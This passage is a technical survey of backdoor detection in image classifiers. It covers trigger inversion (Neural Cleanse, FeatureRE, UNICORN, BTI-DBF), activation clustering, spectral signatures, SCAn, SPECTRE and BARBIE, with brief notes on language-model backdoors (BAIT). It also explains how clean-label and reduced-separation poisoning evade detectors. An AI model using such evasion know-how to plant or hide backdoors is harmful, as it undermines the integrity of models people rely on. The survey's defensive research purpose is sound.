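Xu and colleagues tested BAN on CIFAR-10 with five attacks and three architectures, using a held-out set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. BAN detected 290 of 300 backdoored models and flagged none of 60 clean ones, an overall accuracy of 97.22%. Because they tested only 60 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. Detection took 56 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 19 minutes on ImageNet200.

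The mask needs careful calibration. In one example from the appendix, it kept 96% of the features at λ = 0.7 but only 7% at λ = 0.8. Xu and colleagues use 0.75, midway between the two. For all-to-all backdoors, they propose checking the predictions for each class separately, but their all-to-all experiments test model repair, not detection.

### Clean models have short paths too

A clean model may also have a class that inputs are unusually easy to push into. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls such weaknesses "natural backdoors" and compares them to accidental software bugs, which an attacker can exploit without having planted them. In their TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues hypothesise that models with more of these natural vulnerabilities also cause more false alarms. If so, testing more images won't prevent those false alarms, because the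 clean model does have the weakness being measured.

Comparing classes can help only if the comparison preserves the size of the difference. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method that finds a small change s_k in feature space for each class k, on the assumption that the target needs the smallest. It standardises the lengths of these changes:

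z_k = (‖s_k‖ − mean) / standard deviation

A class with a z_k below a chosen threshold is the suspected target. Suppose nine classes have a path length of 10 and the tenth has a path length of 2. The mean is 9.2, the standard deviation is 2.4, and z for the tenth class is −3. If its path length is 9 instead, the mean is 9.9, the standard deviation is 0.3, and z is still −3. A slightly short path looks as suspicious as a very short one because a single outlier also increases the standard deviation. Dividing by the MAD reduces this problem, but a clean class with a short path would still stand out.

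Detection also depends on whether the path across the boundary uses the backdoor. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed small changes that pushed clean images across any boundary in backdoored vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, at most 0.2% of the changed images reached the target of a Blended backdoor, less than the 1% expected from an even spread over 100 classes. For BadNets and WaNet, the share rose to about 5% at higher poisoning rates, but some other classes had similar shares. The target stood out more on CIFAR-10, and Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that changed images tend to reach it largely in datasets with few classes. This may explain part of the disagreement between Mu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues, although both studies got their conflicting results on CIFAR-10.

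Karayalçin and colleagues then compared the effects of these input changes inside the network with those of the real trigger. For WaNet and another subtle trigger, input changes that reached the target class had effects similar to the trigger's in the middle layers. For BadNets, the effects were similar only in the final layers, where any image that the model assigns to the target class would look similar. A small change can therefore move an image into the target class without using the backdoor, especially when the trigger is a conspicuous patch that small changes can't reproduce.

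AEVA avoids part of this problem by searching for a path to every class and allowing large changes in a few pixels. TRODO is more vulnerable to it because its search follows whichever class is easiest to reach, so a natural weakness in any class can raise its score. BAN flagged none of the ten clean networks that Xu and colleagues trained on ImageNet200, even though that dataset includes 19 kinds of terrier, which a clean network could easily confuse under noise.

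## Reconstructing the trigger

Even in a clean model, small changes computed separately for each image can push inputs across a decision boundary. A trigger must do this with a single pattern on nearly every image, which is harder. Trigger inversion searches for such a pattern, and most versions build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019).

### One mask and one pattern for every image

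Neural Cleanse treats each class t in turn as a possible target. Using the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images, it adjusts a mask m and a pattern p to minimise

average of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ Σ m_j

The average runs over the clean images x, f is the model, and L is the classification loss, which falls as more images get the label t. The second term penalises the size of the mask. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can change them gradually. A value of 0.3, for example, blends 30% of the pattern's colour into the pixel. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust λ so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images to class t. The search produces one candidate trigger per class, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

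The size of the finished mask estimates the smallest shared change that moves images from all the other regions into the region of class t. This is closer to a distance, whereas Model X-ray measures a region's area. Requiring the change to be shared makes a large difference. If images are points on a line and class t covers the stretch from 5 to 6, an image at 1 has to move up by at least 4 and an image at 9 has to move down by at least 3, so no single shift works for both. A backdoor adds a direction in which a single shift works for all the images.

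Every class t has some mask that works, since a mask covering the whole image can replace the image with a genuine picture of class t. For a backdoor's target class, the attacker's trigger also works if it is reliable enough, so the smallest working mask can't be larger than the trigger. With a 4 by 4 patch on a 32 by 32 image, that limit is 16 of 1,024 pixels.

### Finding the odd class out

Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Suppose a model with ten classes gives masks of size 15, 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 75. The median is 65.5 and the MAD is 4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The first class is 50.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 50.5 / 5.93, or about 8.5. Neural Cleanse flags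 a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags this one.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. Six clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and the cutoff doesn't depend on the number of classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. With ten classes, the chance that at least one does is

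1 − 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

This is close to the 20.9% of public CIFAR-10 models that Neural Cleanse flagged in the *SecurityNet* tests. The match may be partly luck, because mask sizes needn't follow a normal distribution. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the same calculation predicts about 29 false alarms. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes in the backdoored version of that model, but none in the clean version.

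The outlier test fails when many classes are targets. If five masks have a size of 15 and five have a size of 65, the median is 40 and every mask is 25 away from it. The MAD is then 25, and every class has an index of about 0.67. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, each with its own trigger. The search still found a smaller mask for every target than for any other class, so a defender who looked at the masks could have spotted the backdoors that the outlier test missed.

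A single trigger is harder to reconstruct when the backdoor is all-to-all. The trigger sends each class to a different target, so it doesn't move all images into one region, and there may be no small shared mask to find. Source-specific backdoors cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked on a digit classifier with one backdoored pair.

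### When the reconstruction differs from the trigger

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger. The table compares the original and reconstructed masks for the six backdoored models. The last two models come from Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons.

| Model | Original trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
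| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| Celebrity faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place in the first four models, but in the Trojan Attack models it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. All six reconstructions still succeeded on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues explain that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the penalty on mask size removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need. The same backdoor can therefore respond to other triggers, some much smaller than the original.

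A smaller mask helps detection because it stands out more, but it can mislead a defender who tries to repair the model. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues used the reconstruction to choose 30% of the neurons in one layer and switch them off. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the reconstruction would have thought the repair had mostly worked. Retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger worked better, reducing the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

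### Triggers that aren't patches

A mask and a fixed pattern describe a patch well, but not a colour filter or a warp, which changes each image differently. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each trigger type. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 95% of the models for patches, 67.5% for warping and 52.5% for an image filter, compared with 50% for guessing.

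One solution is to look for the trigger's effect inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called FeatureRE. It assumes that triggered images share nearly the same values in a small set of features, and that these values lead to the target label whatever the other features are. Suppose a network has four features and outputs the target label whenever the third equals 8. Triggered images then lie on a flat surface in feature space, where the third feature is fixed and the others vary.

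FeatureRE learns a function F that alters images and a mask m that selects features. If h(x) is the feature vector of a clean image and g is the rest of the network, it minimises

L(g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ v), t)

where v is the average feature vector of the altered images F(x). The altered images must stay close to the originals, their selected features must vary little, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the features. Taking v from altered images is important. If the search could choose any feature values, it could pick extreme ones that would produce the label t in a clean model too.

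On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE detected between 18 and 20 of 20 backdoored models for each of four attacks and flagged one of 20 clean models. For the attack that generates a different trigger for each image, FeatureRE detected 19 of 20 models, while K-Arm, a faster method that searches for pixel patches, detected two. FeatureRE also detected nine of ten all-to-all models. It can detect these because it flags a model when the reconstructed feature pattern succeeds more than 80% of the time, without requiring one class to stand out.

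FeatureRE is weaker when backdoor features and ordinary features overlap. It detected eight of ten models with a clean-label backdoor, and Wang and colleagues suspect overlap explains the two misses. When an attacker trained the model to make the two kinds of features overlap, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. This training also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

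UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but also searches for a representation of the image in which they are small:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

The function φ converts pixels into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts them back. For a patch, φ can leave the pixels unchanged. A colour filter changes every pixel, but it might change only a few numbers in a representation that separates colour from brightness. UNICORN approximates φ and φ⁻¹ with two neural networks and limits the mask to about 10% of the new representation. It classified 97.5% of models correctly in the filter test and 92.5% in the warping test.

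The method selects the space in which it measures the mask, so the mask's size no longer has a fixed geometric meaning. Other constraints must rule out changes unrelated to the backdoor. The altered image must look similar to the original, and the trigger's features must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from other images. Removing the second constraint lowered the reconstructed triggers' average success rate from 94.3% to 64.6% on one architecture.

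Even a successfully reconstructed trigger may produce different activations in the network from the attacker's trigger. With the default settings on that architecture, the cosine similarity between the activations from real and reconstructed triggers was 0.88 for a patch but 0.69 for a trigger that reduces colour depth. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch when they applied FeatureRE and UNICORN to triggers that differ from image to image. They argue that a defender knows too little about the backdoor to model it directly, but can use clean images to identify ordinary features.

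Their method, BTI-DBF, begins with the feature mask m that BAN later borrowed, which separates the features needed to classify clean images from the rest. It then trains a generator G to minimise

‖m ⊙ (h(x) − h(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (h(x) − h(G(x)))‖

while keeping G(x) close to x. The generated image should keep the ordinary features of the original and change the others as much as possible. This objective doesn't mention a target class, so the defender needs only one search. But clean networks also have features that the mask can leave out, so a detector still has to check whether the generated images tend to receive the same label.

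BAN (Xu et al.) reports that BTI-DBF can miss ordinary BadNets patches because their features don't stand out enough. It also reports that BTI-DBF's mask tends to keep every feature, leaving none to search for the backdoor. Adding a penalty on the mask's size corrected this.

In a comparison in *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch, but its reconstruction of a Blended trigger looked very different from the real one. A purifier trained on an inaccurate reconstruction may damage an image's ordinary content while leaving the trigger in place, so *REFINE* argues for defences that avoid inversion.

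| Method | What it assumes about the trigger | Search for each class? | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | changes few pixels, in the same way in every image | yes | 14.6 seconds per class on YouTube faces |
| FeatureRE | gives a few features nearly constant values | yes | 531 seconds on CIFAR-10; 8,935 seconds on 200 ImageNet classes |
| UNICORN | changes few values in some representation of the image | yes | 2.7 times Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 |
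| BTI-DBF | changes features that clean images don't need | no | 1.37 times BAN on CIFAR-10; 5.11 times BAN on 200 ImageNet classes |

These methods relax the assumption that the trigger is a small pixel patch, but they still need assumptions. In their 2026 report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues say a main limitation of inversion is that it still relies on a consistent trigger that is small in feature space.

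### Why a search can miss the backdoor

The larger the trigger, the larger the target class's mask can be, and a large enough mask no longer stands out from those of other classes. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since ordinary classes need larger masks when a model has many classes. A defender is therefore most likely to miss large triggers in models with few classes.

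If a model has several triggers for one target, finding one is enough to reject the model, but repairing it requires disabling the others too. When Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions, a single search found only one. Repeating the search and repair three times reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5% on traffic signs.

Gradient descent may also stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller mask exists. A large mask is therefore weak evidence that a class is clean. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) introduces an optimisation method that doesn't use a mask and is intended to make the search easier.

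Local optima are a particular problem for text, where a trigger must consist of actual words. DBS, which Reese and colleagues describe, starts with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and gradually concentrates the weight on one. If it does this too early, the search can get stuck on valid tokens that don't activate the backdoor. Inversion works less well for both images and text when the trigger works only within a narrow neighbourhood of its exact form, because nearby candidates give little guidance for the search.

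### Small triggers in clean models

Inversion can also find natural backdoors in clean models. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* gives the example of a face-recognition dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A model trained on it may identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person.

A stricter threshold for success may not solve this. In object detection, where a model locates and labels several objects in an image, Reese and colleagues report that patches computed for clean models can succeed more than 50% of the time. Reconstructed versions of some real triggers succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so the two ranges overlap.

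Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, tries to filter out these natural triggers. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish images with the reconstructed trigger from the same images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Reese and colleagues report that this filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. FeatureRE uses a similar filter. But such a filter might also dismiss a planted trigger that closely resembles the target class's ordinary features.

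### The cost of searching every class

Searching for a trigger in every class is slow when there are many classes. At 14.6 seconds per class, the 1,283 classes of YouTube faces took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the larger Trojan Attack models, which had 2,622 classes, a full search could take up to 17 days. Looking for source-specific backdoors takes far longer because each pair of source and target classes needs its own search. If each pair in the YouTube faces model also took 14.6 seconds, all 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the classes into groups to reduce the number of searches, but they didn't evaluate this.

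A shortcut for ordinary backdoors runs a few steps of the search for every class, then completes it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random. In a test on YouTube faces, this reduced the time to 1.3 hours and still identified the target.

But early mask sizes can be misleading. In one TrojAI model that Reese and colleagues describe, the target class's mask was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm therefore also factors in how quickly each mask is shrinking and sometimes returns to classes that look unpromising. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another inversion method.

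Object detectors make the search even larger because the trigger could affect any of many boxes in the image. Adapted versions of older inversion methods averaged 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round with a ten-minute limit. ODSCAN, which gradually narrows the search to the most promising boxes and class pairs, took a few hundred seconds.

BAIT, a newer method for language models that write free text, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that output. In a backdoored model, the correct first token makes the next ones much more likely, so the model can produce the rest of the output even without the trigger. BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sequence of words, which an image classifier can't provide because it outputs only a single label.

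## Clustering the activations of training data

Trigger inversion examines a finished model, but a defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, train a network on the suspect data and compare its features for examples that share a label. Poisoned examples have the same label as clean ones, but the network relies on the trigger to predict it, so their features should differ from those of the clean examples. Neither method works for someone who has only the finished model.

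### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, they compress the activations to ten numbers per example, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. They then split the class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps.

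K-means produces two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender has to judge whether the split separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The quickest test is to compare the clusters' sizes. If 15% of a class is poisoned and the split is accurate, the smaller cluster contains about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly.

The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For a single example it is

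(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A class with an average near 0 has no real division.

The slowest test is to train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the removed examples. Suppose the cluster contains 1,000 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 900 of them as "stop" and 10 as "speed limit". The ratio of 10 to 900 is far below the default threshold of 1, so the cluster is probably poisoned. This test also reveals the true class, so the defender can correct the labels and continue training. On MNIST, this repair took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

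With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes mainly from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on traffic signs and film reviews. But these datasets were heavily poisoned. On traffic signs, the backdoor didn't work unless more than 10% of the target class was poisoned.

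Retraining was the most reliable of the three tests in a comparison on ten classes. Its ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Cluster size didn't distinguish the poisoned version from clean classes either, because its smaller cluster held 29% of the examples, compared with 30% in two clean digit classes.

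### Removing the examples that stick out

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in feature space that exposes the poison. Let h_i be the features of example i and μ the average features of its class. The method finds the direction v along which the class varies most, known as the top singular vector, and gives each example the score

τ_i = ((h_i − μ) · v)²

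The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. Suppose 90 clean examples have the value 0 on some feature and 10 poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 1, so each clean example scores 1² = 1 and each poisoned one scores 9² = 81.

The defender has to choose an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class, poisoned or not. Spectral signatures can therefore clean a dataset, but they don't show whether it was poisoned. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the method removes 3,750 images. If the limit is correct, at least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

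Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main results, one round of removal left no poisoned images in 9 of 16 cases. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%, so removing some clean images along with the poisoned ones did little harm. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, remained concerned that Tran and colleagues hadn't tested whether unusual clean examples could mislead the method.

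### Scarce poison and natural subgroups

Tran and colleagues prove that the direction v separates the two groups reliably if

‖μ_p − μ_c‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here μ_p and μ_c are the average features of the poisoned and clean examples, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If σ is 1, the condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7 apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and at least 24.5 apart when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

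A small amount of poison is harder to find because it adds little to the variance of the class. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance D apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. With D = 10, this is 9 if 10% of the class is poisoned, but only 0.99 if 1% is. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 along this line and 4 in another direction, perhaps because the class contains natural subgroups. At 10%, the total variance along the line is 10, so v, the direction of greatest variance, points towards the poison. At 1%, the total is only 1.99, so v follows the natural variation and the method removes unusual clean images instead.

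K-means has a similar weakness. It is designed to find the split that most reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centres. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class and their centre is a distance D from that of the clean examples, separating them reduces this mean by ε(1 − ε)D². Splitting the class into two natural halves with centres a distance d apart reduces it by 0.25d². For k-means to favour separating the poison, D therefore has to be about 1.7 times d when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about five times d when 1% is.

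Both research groups tested classes with obvious subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Clustering still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and in all eight tests their method removed every poisoned car image from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the merged class never has to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, so the two digits' features stay close together. It does have to distinguish both from a 4, and a poisoned 4 still looks like a 4. But these tests used fairly heavy poisoning, so they don't show what happens when a class has natural subgroups and only a little poison.

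A later method, SPECTRE, first rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example with 1% poison, this reduces the natural variance from 4 to 1, so the variance in the poison's direction, 1.99, becomes the largest. The defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that include the poison, so SPECTRE uses an estimate that a small poisoned group can't distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a case where both simpler alternatives fail. Filtering without whitening removes only clean examples, which increases the poisoned share. Ordinary whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, including the poison's, so the poison no longer stands out.

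### When the two groups overlap

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the separation to the trigger dominating the features. When they poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images from a single class, or 0.5% of the data, the network classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target. They also pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and the network gave at least 98.7% of these the target label. Poisoned images from two different source classes had overlapping features, but both groups were distinct from genuine images of the target class.

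With a source-specific backdoor, the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the ordinary features of the source class. Tang and colleagues found that the features of poisoned images then became much harder to distinguish from those of genuine target images. Their detector, SCAn, assumes that lighting, pose and similar factors vary in the same way in every class. It estimates this shared variation using all the classes, then tests whether each class fits one group or two. It also needs a small set of clean images.

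Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether poisoned examples always separate from clean ones. They compared ordinary attacks with two they designed to reduce the separation, using 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the training set. The table shows the share of these images that each defense removed, averaged over three runs.

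| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Source-specific | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, reduced separation | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Patch, reduced separation | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

All four methods failed on the last two attacks. After the defender filtered the data and retrained the network, the blended version still succeeded at least 62% of the time and the patch version at least 93%. Before filtering, the networks' clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the 92.0% achieved by a network trained without poison. Latent separability is therefore common, but an attacker who controls only part of the training data can avoid most of it.

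The older methods also had trouble with some ordinary attacks at this low poisoning rate. Activation clustering removed nothing from the dataset with the blended pattern because it classified the target class as clean. Removing most of the poison isn't always enough to remove the backdoor. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the source-specific poison, but the retrained network still had an attack success rate of 96.4%.

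Even in the two designed attacks, Qi and colleagues found a slight separation between poisoned and clean images when they fitted a boundary using knowledge of which images were poisoned. The detectors also began to find the poisoned images again when there were 1,000 of them, because the network then learned a stronger response to the trigger.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every such defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack, because finding poisoned examples is otherwise ill-defined. Researchers still use separability despite its limits. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes the spectral score in a defence for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model.

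### Carrying the idea over to finished models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, apply separability to finished models without using any images. They cut the network at about the middle layer and compute artificial feature vectors to feed into the second part. For each class k, gradient descent finds an "ordinary" vector that the network assigns to k with high confidence. It then finds an "isolated" vector v by minimising

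L(v, k) − (α / (m − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} L(v, j)

L(v, j) is the classification loss for label j, m is the number of classes, and α weights the second term, which lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. Zhang and colleagues expect the isolated vector to bring out the backdoor's features, because only the target class has them. Without this step, the average true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.8% to 41.3%.

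BARBIE next mixes the isolated vector u_b of one class with the ordinary vector v_k of another:

(1 − β)u_b + βv_k

The relative competition score is the smallest β at which the label changes from b to k. Suppose the second part of the network is linear, u_b favours class b by a margin of 3, and v_k favours class k by a margin of 1. The two classes then tie at β = 0.75. If a backdoor raises the first margin to 9, they tie at β = 0.9. The score is the position of the decision boundary on the line between two points in feature space, so BARBIE is closer to the detectors based on decision regions than to clustering.

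A backdoor can raise or lower the score. In preliminary tests with real triggers, the target class had an average score of 0.65 for a patch and 0.17 for a trigger that varied from image to image, while a clean model's averages were around 0.5. BARBIE therefore compares many numbers with the ranges found in known clean models. For ten classes there are 127 numbers, including the score for every pair of classes, the averages for each class and measures of the overall distribution's shape. With so many comparisons, a clean model can easily fall outside at least one range, and BARBIE flagged 16% to 22% of clean models when it used the original ranges. Widening the ranges reduced this to between 0.3% and 3.7%, but BARBIE then missed more source-specific backdoors.

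Zhang and colleagues tested 200 backdoored models for each attack on each of four datasets. BARBIE detected at least 91% of the models in every test with a trigger that worked on all classes, and at least 84% in every source-specific test. It detected at least 99.6% of the models backdoored with either of the attacks by Qi and colleagues, and every all-to-all model with a trigger that varied from image to image. BARBIE may do well partly because it measures how strongly features control the label, which a backdoor has to affect even if its features lie close to ordinary ones.

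BARBIE needs clean models but no images. In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues set the ranges using 60 of the 200 clean models for each dataset. These models had the same architecture and training data as the ones under test, which may have kept the false positive rate low. When they used reference models from Fashion-MNIST to test CIFAR-10 models instead, the average true positive rate was 78.7% and the false positive rate was 5.7%, even after they had adjusted the settings. Later tests by other researchers found more false alarms, and *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BARBIE detected only 2% of models with one clean-label backdoor.

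## Clean-label, triggerless and semantic backdoors

Methods that search the training data for poison work best when the attacker has mislabelled images from other classes. Detectors for trained models mostly depend on the trigger working on many images. But some attacks use only correct labels, some have no trigger, and some use a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the colour of a car.

### How correctly labelled images can teach a trigger

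Pasting a trigger onto correctly labelled images is rarely enough to plant a backdoor. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small pattern in the corner. Even when they added the pattern to a quarter of the target class's training images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The network could already recognise the images from their content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

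In the update rule for a linear head described earlier, the effect of each triggered image is proportional to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the model's current probability for the target. If the model recognises a bird with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01. If misleading content lowers the probability of "bird" to 20%, the factor is 0.8, 80 times as large.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the marked images harder for a network to classify, but kept the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the target classes. Accuracy on clean images did not appear to change. The network classified the poisoned images correctly during training, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high, so it was relying on the trigger. When they poisoned every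 image in the target class, the network misclassified all images of that class that lacked the trigger.

Correct labels make the poison much harder to spot by eye. To show how easily a defender can find mislabelled poison, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and many were obviously mislabelled. Clean-label poison might also rank high because it is hard to classify, but its labels would look correct to a person checking the images.

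Clean-label attacks also remove the main difference that clustering relies on. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned "birds" are really cats or trucks, so they differ from genuine birds in content as well as in carrying the trigger. In a clean-label attack, they are real birds and differ only in the trigger and the small alterations. They may still form a separate cluster if the network responds strongly to the trigger. But the retraining test by Chen and colleagues trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. Because these images really are birds, the new network may label most of them "bird", in which case the cluster passes as clean.

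### Finding clean-label backdoors in finished models

These difficulties concern the training data. If a single trigger sends images of every class to the target class, the argument that the finished model has an enlarged target region still applies, however the attacker labelled the poisoned images.

AEVA, which measures how concentrated the smallest change into each class is, detected the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues about as well as it detected ordinary BadNets patches. Guo and colleagues tested 60 backdoored models on each dataset. AEVA identified the target in 93.3% of the clean-label models on CIFAR-10, 96.7% on CIFAR-100 and 93.3% on TinyImageNet. For BadNets, the figures were 86.7%, 93.3% and 96.7%. Neural Cleanse was about as accurate as AEVA on the clean-label attack, correctly classifying between 94.2% and 96.7% of all models when 60 clean models were included for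 each dataset.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell, which feeds random vectors to the head, on four clean-label attacks. They used the same version as for all-to-all backdoors, because clean-label backdoors may not produce a single peak at the target either. The table shows how many ResNet-18 models HTell flagged, alongside the results for BARBIE.

| Models tested | HTell, CIFAR-10 | BARBIE, CIFAR-10 | HTell, traffic signs | BARBIE, traffic signs |
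|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (wave pattern) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| LC (label-consistent) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Narcissus (optimised trigger) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DataFree (fine-tuned on substitute data) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Clean models | 2 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

HTell detected 86 of the 88 backdoored models. BARBIE detected 85 but flagged 9 of the 30 clean models, three times as many as HTell. BARBIE's detection rate here is far higher than the 2% that *Checkerboard* reports for one clean-label backdoor. The attacks may differ, but the thresholds probably matter too, since a threshold that flags more clean models will also catch more weak backdoors. Yu and colleagues set the thresholds using another 24 backdoored and 10 clean models, so a defender without suitable reference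 models might do worse.

None of these results shows how well detection works when the attacker poisons very little data. Guo and colleagues report poisoning about 10% of the data. It is unclear what this means for a clean-label attack, because all the poisoned images must belong to the target class, and each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. The 10% may be a share of the target class, or the attack may have added images. Yu and colleagues also used a default rate of 10%, and their tests at 1% covered only patch triggers with wrong labels.

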